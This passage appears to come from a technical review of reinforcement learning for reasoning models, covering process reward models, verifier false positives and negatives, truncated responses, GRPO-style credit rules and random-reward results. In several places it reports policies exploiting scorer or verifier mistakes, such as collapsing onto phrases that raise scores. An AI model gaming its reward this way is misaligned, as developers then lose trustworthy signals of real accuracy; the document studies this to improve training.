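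The process reward model trained on these votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when trained on single checks and 66.4 when trained on checks by a model that could see the right answer. Seeing the answer may have made the labels worse because the model tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right. In reinforcement learning, a version of the process reward model that explains its labels supplied the reward through its verdict. This gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from a verifier with reference answers. All the process reward models used in reinforcement learning were trained on voted labels, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

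### Making generous scorers stricter

PRISM, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, trains the model on pairs of steps instead of single steps. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same prefix, with scores r⁺ and r⁻, and the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Giving both steps high scores doesn't reduce this loss, since it depends only on the difference between the scores. Every pair also contains one step of each kind, which removes the imbalance in the data.

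The human labels provided about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong continuation of the current prefix. Such a step may be true but comes too early, so these pairs teach the model to reject unexplained jumps, which is not quite the same as recognizing mistakes. The researchers also started training with pairs that the model already separated clearly, then moved on to pairs it separated less clearly, and discarded any pair in which it preferred the wrong step. This makes training more stable but removes some of the clearest examples of the error they want to correct.

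On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Step-level J therefore rose from 0.26 to 0.40. When trained on single steps with the additional data, the model still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps, so the additional data alone don't explain the improvement. On ProcessBench, the final version did slightly better than the original on grade-school problems and slightly worse on olympiad problems.

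Agrawal and colleagues also tested the stricter scores as a reward for GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% under the original scores. The stricter scores did less damage, but accuracy was still far below the 71.1% that *VeriGate* reports for training with a verifier. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 14.2% to 15.8%, and it fell slightly on two harder sets. The stricter scorer still accepts nearly half of all wrong steps, so the policy has many errors to exploit.

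### Updating the scorer during training

Gupta and Joshi report that, in the work on PRIME, a fixed process reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. This is a reason to keep updating the scorer, as PRIME does. If the policy starts using a phrase that raises the scores of wrong responses, the scorer trains on those responses and learns to give them lower total scores.

This repair addresses the drift between the scorer and the policy. It needs a reliable verifier, because the scorer would otherwise learn the verifier's mistakes. It also can't correct an error until the policy has exploited it.

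More accurate step scores can't fix a bad rule for combining them. The reward that led to single-step solutions came from TANGO, which trains the scorer and the policy together. Rahman and colleagues used that reward with a fixed scorer, so their experiment doesn't show what joint training would have done. But in the example with 16 solutions, every step score was already right, so updating the scorer would not have changed the single-step solution's advantage.

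## How reward errors and length compound each other

Reward errors and long responses each make training harder, and together they can be much worse. The more choices that remain to be made correctly, the less any one of them changes the chance of success. The noise from verifier errors doesn't shrink in the same way, so it can hide the effect of a single choice.

### Noise that no baseline removes

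With random errors, one last random event happens after the final token, when the verifier gives its verdict. If continuations from a prefix s succeed with probability V(s), they earn a reward with probability FP + J V(s), where FP is the false-positive rate. Each token's advantage therefore shrinks to J times its true size. The telescoping identity becomes

noisy reward − its expected value at the prompt = J × (sum of the true advantages) + ε

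where ε is the difference between the actual verdict and the average verdict on a response that is equally right or wrong.

No baseline can predict ε, because a baseline depends only on the prefix and ε arises after the last prefix is complete. Li makes a similar point about agents in random environments, where some noise remains even with an exact critic.

With 5% errors of each kind, the variance of ε is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, however long the response is. ε accounts for about 20% of the variance of the noisy reward if the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, and 92% if it solves the problem 0.5% of the time.

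### What it costs to measure one fork

In Li's chain of forks, the policy passes each fork with probability p and succeeds only if it passes them all. Let P be the chance of success after the right choice at the current fork. With random errors, a continuation from there earns a reward with probability

m = FP + J P

Before the choice, that probability is FP + J p P. The right token's measured advantage is the difference, J(1 − p)P, and the variance of one continuation's reward is m(1 − m). If we know the value before the token exactly, the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1 when the number of continuations is

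n = m(1 − m) / (J²(1 − p)²P²)

This is a derivation under random errors, not a measurement on a language model. At p = 0.9 it gives the following numbers. All three of the imperfect verifiers have J = 0.9:

| Forks remaining | No errors | 10% false negatives | 5% of each | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 88 | 86 | 82 |
| 20 | 720 | 810 | 1,120 | 1,380 |
| 50 | 19,300 | 21,500 | 240,000 | 435,000 |
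| 100 | 3.8 million | 4.2 million | 8.3 billion | 16 billion |

On short chains, it hardly matters whether reward errors are false positives or false negatives. But with 50 forks remaining, false positives do about 20 times as much harm as false negatives at the same rate.

Of 10,000 continuations with 50 forks remaining, about 52 succeed. A verifier with 10% false negatives rewards about 46 of them. The right token accounts for 4.6 of these rewards, and the total typically varies by about 7 from one sample of 10,000 to the next. A verifier with 5% false negatives and 5% false positives rewards about 49 correct continuations and 497 wrong ones. The token still accounts for 4.6 rewards, but the total now varies by about 23.

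Without false positives, rewards become rarer as P falls, so their variance falls too. This cancels one factor of P in the formula, and the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/P. False positives keep the variance from falling below about FP(1 − FP), so no factor of P cancels and the number of samples is proportional to 1/P². With false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, half of all rewards are false at about 28 remaining forks, and the 1/P² growth dominates beyond that point.

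False positives also make wrong choices harder to recognize. In the error-free chain, every continuation from a wrong token fails, so one continuation is enough if we know the value before the token. When 5% of those failures earn a reward, we need about 5 continuations to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 with 20 forks remaining, and about 2,700 with 50 remaining.

The extra sampling depends on a low success rate as well as a long chain. If developers choose problems that the policy solves 40% of the time, error rates of 5% in each direction raise the number of continuations needed to measure the first fork from about 690 to 860 on a 20-fork problem, and from 4,400 to 5,500 on a 50-fork problem. Both increases are about 24%.

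Choosing such problems is harder with a noisy verifier, though. A problem that the policy never solves appears to have a 5% success rate, and in about a third of groups of 8, at least one wrong response earns a reward. GRPO would learn nothing from these groups with a perfect verifier, but with the noisy one it usually gives each token of one wrong response a credit of +2.65.

### A false positive on an 8,000-token response

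How much damage such a mistake does depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose a group of 8 contains a correct response of 500 tokens, a wrong response of 8,000 tokens that the verifier accepts, and six responses that it rejects. GRPO's formula gives both accepted responses a credit of +1.73 per token. The table shows how much the false positive counts relative to the correct response:

| Rule | Weight per token | Total weight | Typical size of the gradient noise |
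|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/16 | 1 | 1/4 |
| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/2 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/4 |

The last column uses He and colleagues' finding that the variance of a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the response's length. The noise in the sum over tokens is therefore about four times as large for the longer response, before the rule applies its weights.

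Under DAPO and Dr. GRPO, the false positive has far more influence on the update than the correct response. GRPO reduces that influence, but it would reduce the influence of a correct 8,000-token response by the same factor, so it doesn't help the model tell good long responses from bad ones.

GRPO's rule is riskier than DAPO's when short outputs are wrongly accepted. Because GRPO divides by response length, it gives each token of an accepted 10-token output 800 times the weight of a token in an accepted 8,000-token response, whereas DAPO weights them equally. Dividing by length may therefore speed up the kind of collapse onto a stock phrase seen when models judge the responses, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

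### Responses that run out of tokens

Training usually limits the length of a response, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally receives no reward. *DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the aggregation rule, describes this as reward noise, because training can penalize sound reasoning only because it is long.

Treating an unfinished response as a failure is correct if users will run the model with the same token limit. If they will allow more tokens, it is a false negative when the response was on its way to the right answer.

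These false negatives are systematic, since the policy can avoid them by writing less. Suppose a policy can answer immediately and be right 70% of the time, or check its work first and be right 90% of the time. If 30% of the checked responses reach the limit, only 63% of all checked responses earn a reward. Checking raises accuracy by 0.2 but lowers the average reward by 0.07, so training discourages it.

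A length limit affects hard problems most. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that over 75% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH-500. The false-negative rates are probably lower than these figures, because correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones. The paper deliberately uses the limit as a simple way to train for shorter reasoning, and reports a 71% improvement in token efficiency.

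When nearly every response reaches the length limit, most groups may contain no reward, and learning can stall. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls this "reward starvation" and proposes training on three problems at once in an 8,000-token window, instead of one problem in 32,000 tokens. Averaging the reward over N problems also reduces its noise, with a bound proportional to 1/N if the outcomes are independent. But if every token receives the average reward, tokens spent on one problem also get credit for the others.

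Truncation could also set off a feedback loop. In Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments, the training software gave truncated responses a reward of 0. They suggest that a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, more of which reach the length limit. The extra false negatives would lower J further. They offer this as a possible reason training with a negative J didn't match their theory exactly.

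### Should training ignore truncated responses?

The usual alternative to a reward of 0 is masking, which leaves truncated responses out of the update. *DAPO* found that masking made training much more stable and improved accuracy, but later results conflict.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalizing truncated responses worked better than masking them, even though an 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of responses at first. The penalty made responses more economical, and the model still improved in later stages of training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped at an 8,000-token limit, but at 32,000 tokens the model did better without it, especially on code, and wrote more concisely.

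*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques for reasoning, also found that masking had clear benefits at an 8,000-token limit and little benefit for very long reasoning. Masking made responses shorter at the 8,000-token limit and longer at 20,000. On CountDown number puzzles, He et al. found that masking gave the longest responses of the methods they compared and a gradual length penalty gave the shortest, but neither improved accuracy.

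Much of the conflict probably arises because different limits cut off different responses. A short limit stops many responses that would have succeeded, so masking mostly removes false negatives. With a long limit, more of the truncated responses are probably stuck or repeating themselves, so masking removes a deserved penalty. This doesn't explain why *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* disagree at 8,000 tokens, though the difference in the models trained may contribute.

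The effect of masking also depends on whether training drops truncated responses before or after calculating GRPO's credits. In a group with 2 correct responses, 2 wrong ones and 4 truncated ones, calculating the credits first gives the correct responses +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Finished responses get positive credit on average, so training still encourages the policy to finish. If training drops the truncated responses first, the credits are +1 and −1, which average zero. A truncated response then gets no penalty, while a finished wrong answer gets −1. On problems where the policy is likely to be wrong, training would favor writing until the limit.

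Results on coding models are consistent with this. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), masking every truncated response made accuracy rise quickly and then decline, while responses grew toward the limit. Masking 30% of them made responses grow almost as fast. The best results came from masking only the truncated responses that didn't repeat themselves and whose answers weren't wrong. Training was then more stable and reached a higher final accuracy than with full masking or none.

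### Worse verdicts on harder problems

Some verifiers are less accurate on hard problems even when every response finishes. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested a judge that had no reference answers. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. Harder problems usually need longer responses, so these errors probably become more common with length, but the test grouped problems by difficulty, not length.

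A false-negative rate that depends only on the problem weakens the update for that problem without changing its direction. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and the verifier rejects 49% of its correct responses but makes no other errors. The difference in average credit between correct and wrong responses falls by about half under Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, it falls only from 3.33 to 2.32 in large groups. In groups of 8, the share in which no response is rewarded rises from 43% to 66%. The policy therefore learns less from problems it already rarely solves.

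If the verifier instead rejects correct responses to the *same* problem more often when they are long, the direction of the update changes too. Training then favors shorter approaches, even when longer ones are more often correct, as it does with truncation.

### What averaging can and can't remove

A critic trained on rewards with random errors learns to predict FP + J V(s). These values rank prefixes correctly, but the differences between them are smaller. The critic averages ε over many responses, and if λ is well below 1, little of ε reaches the early tokens directly. Repeated continuations also average out random errors, but they require the extra computation calculated above.

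False positives weaken one of Li's proposals for long chains. Li recommends training a critic to predict the logarithm of the value, because each fork then changes the prediction by a fixed amount, however small the value is. At p = 0.9, passing a fork adds 0.105. With 5% errors of each kind, the noisy value levels off near 0.05 when many forks remain, and passing a fork that leaves 50 more adds only 0.0085. Subtracting the false-positive rate first would restore the larger steps, but only if developers know that rate very accurately.

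Critics and continuations reproduce the verifier's systematic errors because both estimate its average reward rather than the chance of a correct answer. In the earlier example, sampling 9,000 continuations instead of nine would estimate more precisely how often responses with a check earn a reward, but the estimate would still be 63% rather than 90%. Similarly, a verifier that rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2" will reject every continuation that ends in "0.5".

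Many real errors fall between the two extremes, like the rule checker's failures that were correlated within a group. If ρ is the correlation, averaging K verdicts reduces the variance of the error only to

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

times that of a single verdict. With that checker's ρ of 0.53, nine continuations are worth about 1.7 independent verdicts, and no number of continuations is worth more than 1.9. The true limit may be higher, because shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. An error shared by all continuations also need not create a false advantage. If a checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, all prefixes have an estimated value of zero, and the credit disappears instead of pointing the wrong way.

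### How noisy training changes length

Few experiments on reward errors report response length. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that models trained on wrong reference answers wrote responses 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of models trained on clean data. On AIME problems, responses averaged 1,343 tokens with clean data and over 300 fewer with wrong answers. Zhu and Kang see this as a sign of weaker reasoning.

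The wrong references were incorrect answers from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the errors depended on the question and were not random. During training, the model earned a 149% higher average reward with these references than with correct ones. It could earn rewards by repeating mistakes it already tended to make, which may be why longer reasoning didn't increase its reward.

Plesner and colleagues found no such difference when they reversed all the rewards in a random 10% of groups. In both models they compared, the median length of responses to Python problems fell during training, and the curves looked similar with and without the errors. However, early responses often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and the errors never changed the penalty for missing code blocks, so there was always an incentive to finish in time. The researchers didn't measure how many responses reached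 the token limit, and they caution that some of the gains may come from finishing answers instead of solving more problems.

These two results don't show how length and reward errors interact, because neither study varied task length. No study appears to have varied response length, reward density and error rate together. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies lists none, and a separate search of preprints also found none. According to the survey, researchers have audited verifiers for long tasks but haven't yet studied how those verifiers affect training.

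The chain model suggests that reward density could matter a great deal in such an experiment. Suppose a step scorer judged directly whether the policy had made the right choice at each fork, with 5% random errors of each kind. At p = 0.9, measuring the advantage of the right choice would take about 6 independent scores, compared with 240,000 final verdicts when 50 forks remain. This holds only if each fork's credit excludes the scores of later steps and the policy can't learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

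## What comparisons between methods show

In a survey, Zhang finds no paper that systematically answers whether, for a fixed compute budget, finer credit trains better reasoners than uniform credit with more samples. Another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), leaves open the related question of whether methods that rely more on predicted values can beat those that learn only from the outcomes of complete responses. Existing experiments support narrower conclusions.

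### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, problems, verifier and response limit for every method. It also requires tuning each method with similar care and repeating training with several random seeds. Every method must also get the same amount of compute, which is harder to arrange.

In the VinePPO experiments, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method 64 training responses per question, not counting the continuations that VinePPO samples to estimate values. The continuations for one response can contain about 50 times as many tokens as the response itself, but they at most doubled the time per round for the 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO has no critic to train, and a continuation only has to be generated, while an extra training response also needs a gradient calculation. VinePPO therefore appears to need far more computation when methods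 are compared by tokens than by hours.

By a rough calculation, when the chance of success is near one half, VinePPO's estimate of a step's credit has a variance of about 0.056 with nine continuations per prefix. Uniform credit has a variance of 0.25, so it needs about 4.5 times as many responses to reduce the noise to the same level. VinePPO is therefore worth using if it doubles the compute needed for training, but not if it multiplies it by 50.

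Zhang conjectures that extra samples are the better use of compute for short reasoning, and finer credit assignment is better for long tasks. This is more plausible for critics than for sampled continuations, because critics make one prediction per token, while the compute needed for sampled continuations grows with roughly the square of response length.

### How often studies meet these conditions

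Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report, including papers on agents:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched baseline with credit for the whole response or trajectory | 40 |
| A test of the credit method's own contribution | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 (another 21 in part) |
| A figure for the extra cost of the credit method | 21 (another 2 give an indirect measure) |
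| Repeated training runs | 10 |

Half of the 42 papers give no measure of uncertainty. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning includes repeated training runs, compared with 9 of the other 27. The papers are not a random sample, and a missing measure of uncertainty doesn't mean that a method fails.

The lack of repeated runs is serious because many reported gains are only a point or two. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing that to 0.5 points takes eight runs per method.

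### The case for finer credit

The cleanest comparison is between VinePPO and PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings, then changed only the value estimates. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer gradient steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with the 1.1-billion-parameter one. At the same accuracy on training problems, VinePPO also did better than PPO on test problems.

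The method also beat GRPO when both trained on the same number of responses, but the timing results compare it only with PPO. The study therefore shows that accurate value estimates work better than inaccurate ones, but not that they beat uniform credit at equal compute. The responses in the study were also short.

For long responses, the strongest evidence comes from methods that train a critic. VC-PPO beat GRPO, and *VAPO*, which builds on VC-PPO, beat DAPO in fewer gradient steps. However, the DAPO score came from an earlier report, and *VAPO* combined seven techniques, including two from DAPO.

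Step scores also helped in PURE and in Fu and colleagues' experiments on longer problems. But PURE used human labels and Fu and colleagues used reference solutions, both of which add information that the outcome reward lacks, so the gains can't be attributed to a better division of the same reward.

### The case for uniform credit

Wang and colleagues compared PPO with four methods that give every token in a response the same credit, including GRPO and their own SPPO. All four beat PPO on average, by 0.6 to 1.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 to 4.0 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

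With the larger model, SPPO reached its best average in about 22 hours, and the SPPO paper reports a 5.9-fold speedup over GRPO. SPPO samples one response per prompt where GRPO samples eight, so sampling more responses per prompt isn't always the best use of compute, even when every token in a response gets the same credit.

PPO may have done worse here than it could have, because Wang and colleagues took most of their baseline settings from a software library's recommended examples.

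The other argument for uniform credit is its record in large training runs. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with rule-based rewards, and according to Gupta and Joshi, this kind of training now underlies most open reasoning models. Uniform credit is therefore good enough to produce strong reasoning models, but nobody has published a matching run with finer credit at that scale, so we don't know whether finer credit would have done worse.

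### What laboratories chose, and why

Most recipes published in 2025 give every token in a response the same credit. Skywork and Nvidia trained their open reasoning models with versions of GRPO, and Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO, which also assigns credit uniformly. ByteDance published two recipes within weeks of each other: DAPO, which assigns uniform credit without a critic, and VAPO, which uses a critic to vary credit across tokens. Companies disclose less about their strongest models, so current practice may differ.

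In its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a process reward model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy will exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes compute and complicates the pipeline.

The second reason has weakened most, because prompted general models and small verifiers that reason in writing now find errors far better than the specialized scorers of that time. Researchers often address the first by simply splitting responses at line breaks, which worked well enough for VinePPO. The third has held up best, since policies have repeatedly learned to exploit step scores and few studies have tested defenses during training.

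### When random rewards work

A surprising result makes many of these comparisons harder to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and changed as follows:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
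| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models tested, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

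Random rewards correspond to J = 0, where theory predicts no learning on average. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's clipping strengthens behavior that the model already favors. Clipping limits the importance ratio, which is a token's new probability divided by its old one. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach it, because even a rise to 100% gives a ratio of only 1.11. Clipping therefore blocks some increases for rare tokens but none for very common ones, so random updates no longer cancel out.

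For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one favored behavior was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Shao and colleagues found that responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5. The switch to code can therefore explain only part of the 21.4-point gain.

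The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before this training began. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did so for 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

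Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was too low. Qwen's base models did much worse when the problem was in the official chat format, and much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of reinforcement-learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting.

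The third explanation is the model's strength. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce, so they harm it less. In this account, clipping mainly makes the model's choices more predictable.

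The newest evidence suggests that none of the three is complete. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one from soon after the switch to more selective, task-focused data. Both trained on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination:

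| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Memorized test answers can't explain gains on new problems, although the later version may have seen similar problems. The two versions trained on the same responses, so the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance can't explain the difference between them.

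In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Training with a random reward still raised one version's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model seems to have learned to use abilities it already had, and Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

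Random rewards are also unreliable. When the later version generated its own responses during training, it gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, so one seed could have given a misleading result. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

### Why this matters for credit assignment

If rewards assigned by coin flip can raise accuracy by 21 points, a new credit method can also raise it without assigning credit well. The method might bring out the model's existing abilities sooner by changing the step size, the amount of clipping or how predictable the model's choices become. A 2-point lead over GRPO on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that the method assigns credit better.

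Reliance on one model family makes the problem worse. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies of verifier error that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Their count doesn't cover studies of credit assignment, but VC-PPO, VAPO and SPPO all used models built on Qwen too. VinePPO's experiments used DeepSeekMath and RhoMath models instead, so its results are less open to this objection.

### Controls that would make a claim credible

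The most informative addition would be a run of each credit method with random outcome rewards. If the finer method still leads, its lead doesn't come from dividing a meaningful reward more accurately. Researchers could also shuffle step scores among the steps of each response, which keeps their sizes but removes any link to the content. In a similar test, Dong and colleagues gave extra weight to random tokens, which raised GRPO's accuracy by less than a point.

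When the verifier makes mistakes, comparing the run with a second one that uses true rewards shows how much those mistakes reduce accuracy. It also helps to track true accuracy alongside the training reward during the first run, because a growing gap between them is a sign that the model is exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

Test problems should be newer than the model's pretraining data. Recent competitions meet this condition but have few problems, with 30 in each year's AIME. Generated problems are plentiful, though they usually cover a narrower range. Checking for contamination by asking the model to complete truncated problems, as Wu and colleagues did, takes little compute.

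A second model family should be pretrained differently from the first. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models that Wang and colleagues trained, for example, don't count as a second family alongside Qwen, because they are Qwen models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Results for each family should be averaged over several seeds, since the best of many runs can look impressive even with random rewards.

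Researchers can check credit estimates directly by sampling continuations before and after a step, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for the critic's values. Even with 256 continuations from each point, the standard error of one step's advantage can reach 0.044, about as large as many of the advantages in a long response. The check therefore needs several hundred steps, and it should compare alternative steps on the same problem so that differences in difficulty don't inflate the agreement. If accuracy improves even though the estimated credit barely correlates with the sampled advantages, something other than accurate credit caused the improvement.
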